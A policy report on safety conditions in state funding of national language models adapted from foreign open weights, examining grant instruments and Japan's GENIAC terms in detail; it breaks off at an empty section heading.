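# Safety conditions attached to state funding of national language models

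## National language models and the foreign weights they are built on

A national language model is a language model that a state supports with money or computing time to serve the country's languages or institutions. Japan, India, Singapore and South Korea all run programmes that support such models. Many of the teams that build them start with a model that a foreign company (Meta or Google in the United States, Mistral in France, Alibaba in China) has already trained and published, and train it further on text in their own language. How safely the resulting model behaves depends on the work of both the foreign company and the local team.

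### From an American model to a Japanese one

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine which piece of text the model is likely to produce next. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). If the developer publishes the file so that others can run and modify it, the model has open weights.

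Meta released *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model with 8 billion weights, in July 2024. Meta pre-trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 1.46 million hours of time on GPUs, the chips used to train such models. In October 2024 a team from what is now the Institute of Science Tokyo and from AIST, a Japanese public research institute, published a Japanese version, tokyotech-llm's *Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B v0.1*. The team started from Meta's weights and trained the model on roughly 200 billion more tokens, mostly Japanese web pages, Wikipedia articles, mathematics and code. This step is called continued pre-training, and it uses the same procedure as before on different text. Swallow is a derivative model of Meta's, which is called the base model.

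After pre-training, a model only continues whatever text it receives. In a shorter step called fine-tuning, the team trains it on selected examples of requests and good replies until it answers like an assistant. Developers usually publish both versions, and the fine-tuned one often has "Instruct" in its name.

The extra Japanese text raised the average score on the team's ten Japanese tests, scored from 0 to 1, from 0.436 for Meta's model to 0.491 for Swallow before fine-tuning. On a set of questions that draws on knowledge of Japan, the score rose from 0.405 to 0.601. Swallow LLM's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026), from the same group, starts from Alibaba's Qwen3, again uses 200 billion tokens, and adds a third stage in which the team rewards the model for correct answers to mathematics problems. AIST lists earlier Swallow models built on Llama, Mistral and Gemma (Google's open model), so a single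 Japanese project has used American, French and Chinese bases within about two years. A funder's safety findings for one base would not automatically hold for the next.

### What comes with the weights

Swallow's additional training text amounts to about one seventy-fifth of what Meta used, so most of the model's ability in English, arithmetic and programming presumably comes from Meta's pre-training.

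Further training can also remove some of that ability. Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) report in *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* that the first Swallow models, built on Llama 2, gained about 7 points on average in Japanese and lost 2 to 5 points in English, even though the team kept a tenth of the training text in English to limit forgetting. With Llama 3.1, the English loss at the 8-billion size shrank to 0.6 points. The Japanese average rose in that release, but this hid a fall from 0.327 to 0.281 in the score for writing code from Japanese instructions. The team tests code, so it could see the drop, and the next version more than recovered it, according to Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.1 Swallow* (2024). A similar drop in an ability that nobody measures could go unnoticed.

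Refusal behaviour, meaning a model's habit of declining requests for, say, help with a weapon, matters most here. Developers instil much of it during fine-tuning, so what a team inherits depends on whether it starts from a base model, which has only been pre-trained, or from a fine-tuned assistant. The first Llama 3.1 Swallow started from Meta's base model, which had not gone through Meta's safety fine-tuning. The second version of the 8B Instruct model started from Meta's Instruct model, which had. With Qwen3, the Swallow team used the base model at 8 billion parameters and the assistant at 32 billion, because Alibaba had not published a base model at that size. A team that starts from a base model has to supply most of the refusal training itself, while one that starts from an assistant can weaken the refusals it inherits through further training, even when the new examples contain nothing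 harmful, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

The Swallow team probably would not have noticed a change in refusals from the scores it published with the October 2024 release. Those scores cover ten Japanese and nine English tests of knowledge, translation, reasoning and code, and none of the tests measures refusals. The team warns users that it has not tuned the models for safety.

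Safety also depends on whether the foreign base model supports the national language. *Llama 3.1 8B* supports eight languages, including Hindi and Thai but not Japanese. Meta strongly discourages developers from using the model for conversation in unsupported languages unless they add their own fine-tuning and controls. An Indian or Thai team therefore starts in a somewhat better position than a Japanese one. Even so, *SEA-HELM* (2025), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, cites earlier findings that models are more likely to give unsafe answers when the prompt is in a language with little training text.

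A national model can also inherit behaviour from the model that writes its fine-tuning examples. For the mid-2025 update, Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.1 Swallow v0.5* (2025), the team translated real users' requests into Japanese and used replies from Google's Gemma 3 as fine-tuning examples. The resulting model was built on Meta's weights but got part of its manner of answering from a Google model.

Legal terms also carry over from both the base weights and the training data. Anyone who distributes a Llama derivative must include a copy of Meta's licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. Users must also avoid a list of prohibited uses. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and they must then delete the model. Users of the Instruct versions of Swallow must also follow Google's use restrictions, because those versions were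 trained on examples written by Gemma. For Qwen3 Swallow, the team rebuilt its training data so that it could release the model under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that freely allows research and commercial use.

Meta's licence terms mostly concern labelling and use. They require licensees to tell end users about known dangers, but a danger becomes known only if somebody looks for it, and Meta merely says that developers "should" test and tune for safety before they deploy an application.

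### Why states pay, and why adapting is cheaper

The most obvious reason is language coverage. Fujii and colleagues cite an estimate of about nine English web pages for every Japanese one, and models that learn mainly from English do worse in languages with a very different grammar and script. In Meta's own results, its 8-billion-parameter model scores about 62 in Spanish, 51 in Hindi and 50 in Thai on a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Poor coverage also makes each use more expensive, because the same text takes more tokens. Llama 2 had no token for the Japanese character for "cat" and had to split it into three tokens that had no meaning on their own. When the Swallow team added 11,176 Japanese entries to the vocabulary, the same Japanese text took 56% fewer tokens.

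Dependence on foreign suppliers is a separate concern. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, argue that access to the strongest models now depends on decisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, and cite a temporary US ban on one Anthropic model. They don't think open weights solve the problem, since licences are tightening and a company that publishes its model this year may not publish the next. In their view, the only full remedy is for a country to pre-train its own model on its own hardware. This is commentary for investors, and it moves rather quickly from claims about the most capable models to claims about all models. It does seem right, more narrowly, that a team using downloaded open weights still relies on the supplier for a better base model, even though it can keep running the weights it has, within the licence, whatever the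 supplier does next.

Another motive is industrial policy. In *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026), Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) justifies its support by citing intensifying international competition and the country's need for its own development capability. It also mentions labour shortages among the problems that AI might ease. IndiaAI, the body that runs India's programme, wants "indigenous" models trained on Indian data. For a funder with this aim, the engineers who learn to build models may matter as much as the model.

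Adaptation serves the first of these purposes very well for its cost. At a fixed model size, computation grows roughly in line with the number of tokens. By a rough calculation from Meta's figures, training on 200 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion would take about 20,000 GPU hours instead of 1.46 million, though the Swallow team has not published this number. The full cost is higher because the team also filtered its Japanese text out of about 250 billion archived web pages, spent about a month removing duplicates, and ran more than 400 experiments between April and October 2024. A university group can still afford this, and the first Swallow models beat Japanese models of similar size trained from scratch by 8 to 17 points.

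That comparison dates from 2023, and the gap in cost may matter less now. Kan and colleagues put the total computing cost of Motif 3, a strong Korean model trained from scratch, at about $15 million, including experiments. That is far more than a Swallow-style adaptation should cost, but it is a small amount for a national budget.

### How the support arrives

State support comes in several forms, and the form affects when the funder can ask for something in return.

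With a cash grant, the state pays some of a project's costs and can attach conditions to each instalment. South Korea gave each team in its programme about $2 million to buy data, according to Kan and colleagues. Subsidised compute works similarly, except that the grantee (the company, university or institute receiving support) gets processor time or a discount on it. This is the core of METI's scheme and the largest item in India's programme, where computing capacity accounts for 4,563 of the 10,372 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), according to an answer in the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024). Access to the machines gives the funder leverage over the grantee until training ends or shortly afterwards.

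A prize pays for a completed result. The organiser decides what the judges measure, but has little say over what a winner does later. South Korea's programme partly resembles a prize, since it eliminates teams at intervals and moves their resources to the remaining teams. In procurement, the state is a customer and can write tests into the contract and refuse delivery if the model fails them. This makes procurement potentially the strictest form of funding.

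Finally, a public body can build the model itself. Japan's National Institute of Informatics built LLM-jp-4, training it on AIST's computing facility. The institute reports that the model beats GPT-4o on a Japanese conversation test. This arrangement has no grantee, so any safety duty would have to come from the institute's own rules or its parent ministry.

Real projects mix these forms. For example, AIST researchers helped build Swallow, and AIST supplied computing time. The team also credits projects of the education ministry and of NEDO, the Japanese agency that funds industrial technology.

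Four programmes matter most for what follows. Japan's is the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC), which METI and NEDO have run since February 2024.

The Ministry of Electronics & IT sponsors the IndiaAI Mission, which India's cabinet approved on 7 March 2024 (Ministry of Electronics & IT, *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission*, 2024). The call for proposals for foundation models, large general-purpose models that others can adapt, opened on 30 January 2025.

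Singapore announced its National Multimodal Large Language Model Programme in December 2023. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, leads it with AI Singapore, a state-backed research programme.

South Korea announced its Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. The sponsor is the Ministry of Science and ICT.

### Who answers for the adapted model

If a national language model adapted from foreign weights with public money gives a user dangerous instructions in Japanese, four parties could be held responsible, and each has a fair argument that another should be.

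The base developer knows the original model best and has usually tested it most. Meta had experts attack Llama 3.1 with hostile prompts and studied whether the model would help with chemical or biological weapons. But Meta cannot test a derivative that does not exist yet. It supplies the weights "as is" and makes developers who extend the model to other languages responsible for safe use in those languages.

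The grantee made the last change to the weights and is the first who could test the result. It is less certain that the grantee can also fix any problems it finds. For example, the Swallow team had to abandon an update of its 70-billion-parameter model halfway when AIST's older computing facility closed in October 2024.

A funder chooses whom to pay and can withhold the money, even though it doesn't train or run the model and its staff may not have the skills to judge a safety test.

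The deployer, the company or public office that offers the model to users, knows who those users are and can add filters around the model, as Meta already expects deployers to do. But it may know little about which base model was used or how later training changed it.

Meta's terms settle the matter only between Meta and its licensees, in Meta's favour. The funder's call for proposals and grant rules largely determine which of the other three has to test the adapted model before people use it.

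## What counts as a safety condition

A safety condition is a duty to test, document or limit a model's harmful behaviour, where selection, payment or keeping the grant depends on meeting it. A requirement does not count if it has little to do with harm, or if a grantee can ignore it without consequence.

The idea comes from industrial policy. In *Industrial policy with conditionalities*, the economists Mazzucato and Rodrik (2026) use "conditionality" for what a firm undertakes in return for a public benefit, excluding the activity that the subsidy directly pays for. Under an export subsidy, for example, a requirement to train workers is a condition, but exporting more is not. Similarly, a grantee that uses money for Thai models to build a better Thai model is only doing what the grant pays for. Checking whether the model helps people make poisons is extra work, which the grantee might well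 skip if nobody asked for it. Some teams would run such checks anyway, so a condition changes little for them unless they run short of time.

### Five places for a requirement

The same sentence about safety can have very different force depending on where the funder puts it.

| Where the requirement stands | Who checks it, and when | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | The funder's staff, before review | Rejection |
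| Scored criterion | Reviewers, as they compare proposals | A lower score |
| Term of the grant agreement | The funder, auditors or outside experts, during the project and sometimes after it | An order to correct, withheld payment, a smaller grant or repayment |
| Milestone that releases payment | The funder, before an instalment | The payment waits or never comes |
| Guidance | Nobody has to | Nothing |

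Most eligibility rules only select among applicants. Mazzucato and Rodrik do not count a limit on a firm's size as a condition, because nobody intends it to change what the firm does. They do count a rule that leads firms to adopt clean technology in order to qualify. So "applicants must have a written procedure for handling reports of harmful outputs" would be a safety condition if some applicants had to write the procedure to qualify. But the funder checks eligibility before the new model exists, so an eligibility rule can cover the applicant's practices but not the finished model's behaviour.

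When safety is a scored criterion, a proposal can make up for a weak answer on safety with higher marks elsewhere. If safety is worth 10 points out of 100, a proposal that scores 0 on safety and 85 on everything else beats one that scores 10 on safety and 70 on everything else. A minimum mark for safety would prevent this, and would in effect be an eligibility rule.

Applicants may not know what earns points. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025), a study of US notices of funding opportunity, describes a grant for laser-made maps of building interiors. Applicants had to explain how they would use the lasers safely and how they would warn occupants. The scoring section didn't mention laser safety, so applicants were left to guess whether it counted towards "technical merit".

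Reviewers also judge only promises, which bind the winner if the funder writes them into the agreement. The European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), the template agreement for EU research grants, includes the project description as an annex, and the Commission can cut a team's grant if it does not carry out the project properly. EU rules don't bind Asian grantees, but the template is public and shows how such terms work.

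Under the same template, the Commission can review a project while it runs and for a set time afterwards, bring in outside experts and visit the premises. If it finds a serious breach, it can suspend payments or reduce the grant in proportion to the severity and duration of the breach. Under eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance*, a section of the online federal regulations, a US federal agency can first impose specific conditions on the grantee. If it decides that these cannot fix the problem, it can withhold payment until the grantee does, refuse to cover the related costs, end the award or deny further funds.

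Japanese law is strict about grants the state has already paid. The Government of Japan's *補助金等に係る予算の執行の適正化に関する法律* (1955), the act on state subsidies, lets a minister order a grantee to follow the conditions of its grant and halt the project if the grantee disobeys. The minister can also cancel the grant, even after settling the final amount, and must then demand the money back. The grantee normally owes a surcharge of 10.95% a year from the day it received the money, or 21.9 million yen on 100 million yen held for two years.

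The act also limits the minister, whose conditions must be fair and must not interfere with the grantee more than the grant's purpose requires. A ministry that states the grant's purpose as "a capable Japanese model" would presumably find it harder to justify a heavy red-teaming duty than one that also mentions safe public use.

"Agreement" is a slightly loose word for these Japanese grants. According to Chiba Prefecture's *千葉県政策法務ニュースレター* (2019), a legal newsletter, a state subsidy rests on an administrative decision, whereas a local government's subsidy usually rests on a contract. The binding terms may therefore appear in a notice of decision. They can also outlast the project. The Government of Japan's *補助金等に係る予算の執行の適正化に関する法律施行令（抄）* (1955), the order that implements the act, provides for conditions that apply after completion. Such conditions matter for open weights, which people may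 keep downloading for years after the last payment.

Safety conditions depend on someone enforcing them. Bateyko and Levy report that US agencies rarely use their power to recover money from grantees that stray from a grant's goals, and that they check more for fraud than for poor performance.

A milestone avoids much of that difficulty, because the grantee has to produce the result before it gets paid. In the EU template, the Commission can suspend the deadline for a payment when a required report is missing or incomplete. A funder that supplies computing time could hold back the next block of processor hours in the same way. Milestones are weakest at the end of the project, because the team can't test the finished model until training is done. The funder therefore has to keep some of the money back until then.

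Guidance has no such force, and the US record suggests that funders may not act on it. The White House budget office suggested that agencies could voluntarily apply its AI risk practices to grants. Bateyko and Levy read 22 agency plans for complying with the office's AI guidance and found two cursory mentions of grants or financial assistance. They did find one January 2025 notice in which the National Institute of Justice required applicants to identify the safety and rights risks of the AI they planned to use in their studies. A funder can turn guidance into a requirement this way, by copying its content into a call or an agreement.

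### Three kinds of duty and their lookalikes

Safety testing measures harmful, biased or exploitable behaviour. A team might put 500 harmful requests in Hindi to a model and count how many it answers. An ability benchmark also consists of questions and a score, and funders have good reason to want one, since they can use it to see whether their money bought a better model. The 19 tests the Swallow team published with its October 2024 release are all ability benchmarks. Sometimes the two kinds of test differ only in how the score is used. A chemistry exam normally measures ability, but it becomes a safety test if the developer uses it to judge whether the model knows enough to help someone make a weapon.

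In red-teaming, testers try to make the model behave harmfully so that the developer can find and fix weaknesses. They have no fixed list of questions, so they can rephrase a refused request, invent a story around it or switch to another language. Funders may also ask for "security testing", which usually means attacking computer systems to help stop outsiders from stealing data or weights. The security rules in the EU template are even less like red-teaming, since they deal with sensitive and classified information. Protecting a server doesn't stop the model on it from giving harmful answers, such as how to make a poison, and theft of a model's weights hardly matters if they are already public.

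Documentation for an adapted model should cover the base model and its version, the licence, the training data, known limits and test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as common practice for developers to publish test results in a "model card" or "system card", along with basic details about training and limitations. One reason for a state to insist on such information, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), is that a government that buys AI needs it for due diligence. The name of the base model is probably the most useful item, because a ministry or company can then look up faults that others have already found in it. But documentation alone doesn't make a model behave better, and unless the funder also requires tests, a grantee can comply by writing that it ran none.

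Copyright checks produce similar paperwork, such as a list of data sources with the permission for each. The list shows that the grantee may use the text, but not whether the text taught the model to insult a minority. Rules that protect trade secrets can also prevent deployers from seeing the funder's safety file, however thorough it is. Under the EU template, the funder and the grantee must keep confidential anything either has marked as sensitive, and the grantee can object to an outside reviewer on grounds of commercial confidentiality.

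Research ethics review mostly concerns how people carry out research. The EU's specific rules cover privacy, research integrity, human embryos and cloning, and they require approval from an ethics committee before any task that raises ethical issues. A committee could approve a language-model project because the people who wrote the training examples had consented, without anyone having tested the model. However, EU ethics panels can add requirements, and could in principle ask for tests of the model's answers.

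Domestic-origin rules protect a state's independence. In some EU calls, grantees must keep their results free from control by countries outside an approved list. Pamilih's commentary on Mazzucato and Rodrik's paper gives a related American example. Firms that take money under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor plants, face limits on expanding chip production in "countries of concern". Such rules are conditions because they change what firms do, at some cost to them, but they aren't safety conditions. A model that a national team trains from random weights may well be less safe than one adapted from a thoroughly tested foreign base. Checking a model's origin can still reveal which base the team used, which a deployer would want to know.

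### Six invented clauses

None of the following clauses comes from a real programme.

"Before the second payment, the grantee shall test the model on a set of harmful requests in the national language and report the results." This clause is a safety condition in the full sense because it is a milestone that requires safety testing. But it sets no pass mark, so a grantee whose model answers every harmful request still complies if it reports that result.

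A funder that writes "Proposals may earn up to ten points for a red-teaming plan" has created a scored criterion. An applicant can forgo the points, and a winner has to carry out its plan only if the plan becomes part of the funding agreement.

An agreement term such as "the model shall be safe and ethical" counts as a safety condition because it is binding and concerns harmful behaviour, but it is weak. Mazzucato and Rodrik ask whether a condition has measurable criteria and who makes the assessment, and this clause specifies neither. A funder could perhaps invoke it after a scandal, when the harm is obvious, but would struggle to use it to demand a particular test beforehand. The EU template has a comparable phrase, "the highest ethical standards", and a breach can reduce the grant. However, the phrase applies to how the grantee carries out the project, and a team could conduct its research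 impeccably and still produce a dangerous model.

A grant clause that reads "The grantee shall publish benchmark results" requires the grantee only to document the model's abilities, since a table of translation and mathematics scores would satisfy it. The clause would become a safety condition if the funder listed the benchmarks and at least one of them measured harm.

The clause "The grantee shall disclose external models on request" is harder to classify. It creates a narrow documentation duty, because the base model belongs in any safety documentation and the grantee must answer if the funder asks. But the grantee discloses nothing unless asked, and the answer goes to the funder, not to the people who use the model. The funder's motive could just as well be to check that the model is of domestic origin. The clause may also add less than it seems to, because general grant rules can already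 give the funder a similar power. The EU template, for example, requires grantees to supply any information the Commission requests to verify that they are carrying out the project properly.

The clause "The grantee shall follow national AI guidelines where appropriate" looks binding because it uses "shall", but "where appropriate" seems to leave the decision to the grantee, so the clause is much closer to guidance. It would have some force if the grantee had to follow the guidelines or explain in writing why it had not, because the funder would then at least receive a document it could check.

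### What a silent document can show

A funder can spread its requirements over several documents, so someone who reads only the call for proposals could miss most of them. The call sets out what applicants should offer, and the proposal form may include questions about risks. General rules apply to every grant, while a research plan and a signed agreement bind a single grantee and may never become public. For example, the *Innovative Research and Development Promotion Fund Subsidy Guidelines* from AMED, Japan's medical research funder, make one subsidy subject to the national subsidy act, its implementing order, other laws and the agency's own guidelines, including later revisions.

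Even a complete template leaves out the details of individual grants. The EU template, for example, has a blank section for the project description. In a disclaimer on an earlier draft, the *General Model Grant Agreement* (2021), the European Commission warns that only the agreement the parties sign is legally binding. The signed agreement might include a red-teaming task that the template lacks, or omit an optional clause that the template contains.

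The absence of a condition from one layer therefore does not show that it is absent from the others. If a call contains no red-teaming duty, the grantee may still have one under the grant rules, the research plan or the signed agreement. A reader would need to check all of these before concluding that the grantee has no such duty.

When many funding documents omit safety conditions, that is evidence of what funders usually do. Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 US grant notices from 2009 to 2024 and identified 407 that funded AI or encouraged grantees to use it. Only nine grant programmes had review criteria or conditions specific to AI. The researchers also found very few national or agency-wide rules on AI in grants. Their count would miss any term that an agency wrote only into an individual award.

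The timing of a condition also matters, because US agencies can rarely add rules once funding has begun, according to Bateyko and Levy. The US housing department faced this problem after it paid for security cameras in public housing. Some housing officials used the cameras with facial recognition to track their tenants, and when members of Congress demanded action, the department replied that the officials had broken no rules. It could ban automated surveillance only in future grants. In Japan, by contrast, a condition can first appear after a call has closed. Under the Government of Japan's subsidy act, the minister notifies the applicant of any conditions when awarding the grant, and an applicant who objects can withdraw.

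## Japan: what GENIAC requires of its grantees

METI sets the policy for GENIAC, and NEDO selects the grantees, pays them and follows their progress. Grantees' duties are spread across METI's research and development plan, NEDO's application guide and proposal form, and the grant rules that apply after selection. None of the criteria for rating proposals in 2025 and 2026 mentions safety testing or red-teaming. NEDO does impose one detailed duty that it can check and enforce, if necessary by cancelling the grant, but that duty is meant to stop valuable technology from leaking.

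### METI's notice before the 2025 call

METI first set out the 2025 terms in *「競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」次回公募に関する検討状況について*, a notice published before the call opened so that applicants could start preparing. METI planned to support three kinds of project: building a model from scratch, continuing the pre-training of any existing model, and fine-tuning a model developed in Japan. A model counts as developed in Japan if its developer is a company or university that is legally registered in Japan and has a development site there.

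A team could therefore use state money to train Alibaba's Qwen on large amounts of Japanese text, but not merely to fine-tune it on selected examples. METI doesn't explain why it treats the two differently, though large-scale training presumably does more for Japan's own development capability. The rule may also affect safety, because it steers teams that want to start from a foreign model towards the kind of training that usually changes the model more, so they have more to test.

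Under the notice, grantees must also measure their model's performance regularly and send the results to METI, NEDO and a contractor that supports the developers. They can use existing benchmarks or design their own, but must follow official instructions on the details and publish results once the project ends. They may not train the model on the benchmark data, which would inflate the scores. The stated goal is to verify that the model compares well internationally, and METI's example of a target is a given percentage of the best machine-translation performance. These benchmarks measure ability, although officials could perhaps use their instructions on the details to ask for a test of harmful answers.

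Another clause applies more directly to foreign models, since it covers the external AI models that a grantee uses for continued pre-training, generating training data or similar work. If METI, NEDO or the contractor asks about such a model, the grantee must answer and, where necessary, follow their instructions on the external models it uses. According to NEDO's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発*, a set of one-page summaries of the 2026 projects, the online marketplace Mercari is building a search model on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Mercari also plans to use Llama 4, Qwen and other models to write 3 million product reviews as training text, so a clause limited to the base model would not cover its use of Llama 4.

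The power to give instructions makes this clause stronger than a duty to disclose alone. Officials could in principle tell a grantee to test an external model for unsafe behaviour, or to replace it, but the notice does not require them to do so. METI gives no reason for the clause, which could just as easily be meant to address licences or dependence on foreign suppliers as safety.

### The scoring tables for 2025 and 2026

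NEDO's application guide for the call that ran from 14 March to 8 May 2025 is *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領* (2025). Its guide for the call that ran from 27 January to 19 March 2026 is *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026). In both years, applicants needed technical ability, sound finances, competent administration, a concrete plan for commercial use and a development site in Japan. METI reviewed the eligible proposals, and NEDO then did its own review.

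| What reviewers rated | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory item | Fit with the programme's purpose; no infringement of intellectual property in data or existing models | The same |
| Technical content | Novelty, ambitious numerical targets, feasibility, secured computing time | The same |
| Team | Experience with models and GPUs, results of earlier GENIAC projects, users' opinions of earlier models | The same |
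| Openness | Publication of development details, model, code and data sets | Publication of know-how and of the results of any trial |
| Trial with users | Counts in the applicant's favour | Earns extra points, with more for a trial abroad |
| Route to market | Market size, plan for practical use, thought given to expansion abroad | The same |

The tables don't list weights, so applicants can't tell how much each item matters. Companies could earn extra points for holding official certificates for supporting women's careers, working parents or young employees, or for promising to raise wages, but not specifically for a red-teaming plan. An applicant could describe safety tests in its development plan, but it would have to guess whether reviewers would give it credit for them.

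The mandatory item may impose a few safety terms indirectly. A team that builds on Llama and ignores Meta's list of prohibited uses breaches the licence, and so arguably infringes Meta's rights in an existing model. The item would add no safety terms for a team that builds on a model licensed under Apache 2.0, which has no such list.

The 2026 table rewards trials more clearly than the 2025 one. In a trial, the grantee deploys the model in a company or offers it free to individuals, then collects usage data and feedback. NEDO suggests measuring, for example, hours saved, gains in accuracy and staff satisfaction. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, plans such a trial. It will continue pre-training a model in the trillion-parameter class and offer it as a chat service to Japanese speakers in Japan. A team can thus gain points by offering the public a new model within about six months, but no item covers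 how the team will check beforehand how the model responds to dangerous requests. Sakana AI may well run such checks. In its published summary, the company promises to verify the model's reliability but gives no details.

It would be hard to write one safety test for every grantee because their models differ so much. The 16 projects of 2026 include a model that estimates ageing from DNA in blood samples and another that predicts the properties of materials. Five hundred harmful requests in Japanese would be a sensible test for Sakana AI's chat service but mostly useless for a materials model. NEDO could have asked each applicant to name its model's main risks, just as it already asks each one to propose a performance target suited to its own model.

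The change in the openness item also affects documentation. In 2025 reviewers considered how much an applicant would disclose about its development and training data, although NEDO did not require publication. In 2026 NEDO asked grantees to share know-how through blog posts or talks, and said this did not necessarily include data sets, code or models. A post about efficient GPU use would meet that request but give a deployer no information about the model's faults. The public summaries often do not identify the base model either. Only three of the 16 name the existing model the team starts from, and at least four others describe further training of an existing or open model without naming it.

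### Which duties the later documents confirm

METI warned in its notice that the terms could change and referred applicants to the forthcoming research plan and application guide. Some of the terms clearly remained, since NEDO selected projects that continue the pre-training of foreign models, and reviewers in both years rated the applicant's numerical performance target.

The limit on fine-tuning is less certain. Spectee, which is building a model to detect disasters from social media posts, stays within it by fine-tuning PLaMo, a Japanese model. However, NEDO's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発*, the equivalent summaries for 2025, lists several fine-tuned versions of Wan 2.1, a video model from Alibaba, among the models AIdeaLab would develop. AIdeaLab's main product was to be a larger video model of its own, so NEDO may have accepted the fine-tuned versions as steps towards it.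 The final rule may also have been looser than the notice.

The duty to publish benchmark results and the clause on external models remain unconfirmed for both years. Neither appears among the eligibility conditions or scored items in the two guides, and the 2026 list of what grantees should publish does not include benchmark results. Both requirements would most naturally appear in each year's research plan, to which each guide refers applicants for the content of the work.

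An older edition of that plan, which the Government of Japan issued on 28 June 2024, does not resolve the question, because METI left the description of GENIAC's model-development theme out of the published text. The plan does show that METI can give grantees instructions when it considers this necessary to keep the programme running smoothly, and that NEDO can do so while tracking progress. The state also budgeted up to 750 million yen for a contractor whose tasks included evaluating the performance of the funded models, running events and introducing developers to owners of data. The government could presumably have added safety tests to that contractor's work without asking anything new of the grantees.

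GENIAC projects had no fixed checkpoint under the 2024 plan. Most projects in the wider programme undergo a stage-gate review about halfway through, and those that fail have to stop within months. METI exempted GENIAC from this review. It also set no interim targets, citing the projects' short length. A bad safety test result halfway through would therefore not have triggered a decision on whether to continue, unless an official chose to intervene.

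Safety testing was neither an eligibility condition nor a scored criterion in the two guides. The 2025 or 2026 grantees could still have a safety duty under their year's research plan, the grant rules or the proposal form, where NEDO might ask applicants about risks. NEDO can also attach conditions to an individual award.

### Who pays for a safety test

NEDO budgeted about 10 billion yen for each call. If it spent the whole amount in 2026, the 16 projects would receive an average of about 625 million yen each. Large firms get back half of their eligible costs and smaller firms get back two thirds, so a smaller firm that rents GPUs for 600 million yen pays 200 million itself, while a large firm pays 300 million.

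The grantee pays all costs that NEDO doesn't recognise as eligible. In 2025 NEDO recognised only computing time and data work that the grantee contracted out. In 2026 it kept those limits for large firms but let small ones also claim consumables, other outsourced work, general expenses and travel for trials abroad. Neither year's cost rules mention safety testing, so the table below applies NEDO's categories to four likely expenses. NEDO might decide differently in a particular case.

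| Safety expense | 2025, all firms | 2026, large firms | 2026, small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time to run test questions | Probably eligible | Probably eligible | Probably eligible |
| A contractor who writes harmful requests and good refusals as training data | Probably eligible | Probably eligible | Probably eligible |
| An outside red team that attacks the finished model | Probably not | Probably not | Probably eligible |
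| The grantee's own staff as testers | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Computing time is the safest of these claims, because METI's notice described the support as compute for developing and evaluating a model, and a safety test is a form of evaluation. The cost of human testers is harder to claim. Paying a contractor to write 500 harmful requests in Japanese so that the model can learn to refuse them is data work, but if the contractor enters the same requests into the finished model and records the responses, that is testing, and a large firm has no obvious category for the bill. The firm could try to argue that the transcripts will serve as training data for the next version.

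Grantees can partly avoid these limits through joint research with academic institutions, which NEDO funds in full but only within the same cost categories. A large firm could have a university test its model and recover all of the computing costs, but apparently not the salaries of the researchers who read the model's answers.

NEDO may have reasoned that large firms can afford their own testers, which is probably true. Small firms also gain more from the 2026 rules because they are less likely to employ anyone with red-teaming experience. Still, a team with six months and a short list of refundable costs has a reason to focus on work the grant covers.

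The list of eligible costs has grown with each revision. The Government of Japan's 2024 plan covered only computing time. Outsourced data work was eligible by 2025, and in 2026 small firms could also claim the other categories of cost. If NEDO added safety testing for large firms, that would be a similar extension.

### The duty to prevent technology leaks

NEDO's rules on technology leaks are far more specific than anything in the guides about a model's behaviour. Applicants already had to submit a check sheet on leaks in 2025, and NEDO spells out the duty in the 2026 guide.

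The applicant submits the check sheet on its current precautions with the proposal. It does not have to include evidence at this stage, but NEDO may attach conditions to the award if the precautions look inadequate. The grantee then has to identify its core technologies, meaning those central to the project's results and not publicly known, and give as few employees as possible access to them. It must also offer these employees pay or positions good enough to discourage them from leaving, obtain a confidentiality pledge from any who do leave, and try to get them to agree not to work for a competitor. Suppliers and research partners that hold any of the technology have to sign confidentiality agreements and take similar precautions, which the grantee reviews regularly.

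After selection, NEDO can ask for a report at any time. If it finds the precautions inadequate, it can request corrections, and if the grantee doesn't comply, it can take measures equivalent to cancelling the grant. The duty concerns security rather than safety, but it has most of what makes a grant condition effective: someone checks compliance, the required measures are concrete, and the funder can raise the penalty in steps.

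When a grantee adapts a foreign model from open weights, the duty to protect core technologies covers only what the grantee added, such as private training data, unpublished methods and perhaps the new weights if it doesn't release them. The base model isn't a core technology, because anyone can download it. The grantee's additions also make the new model behave differently from the one the foreign developer tested.

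NEDO would have to adapt the scheme to use it for safety. The check sheet covers procedures in place when an organisation applies, so NEDO would need a second sheet, with test results for the finished model, before it settled the final payment. It would also need staff or advisers who could tell a serious test from a superficial one, which is harder than confirming that an employee has signed a pledge.

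NEDO already stays in contact with its grantees long enough to receive such results. Under the 2025 guide, a grantee must inform NEDO a month before issuing a press release on the project's results, or two months before holding a press conference. It must then report on its commercial progress every year for five years. Other duties in the guide carry heavy penalties. NEDO can cancel all or part of a grant over a breach of export controls, and it bars researchers from its programmes for ten years if they divert funds for personal gain.

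### Asilla's security-camera models

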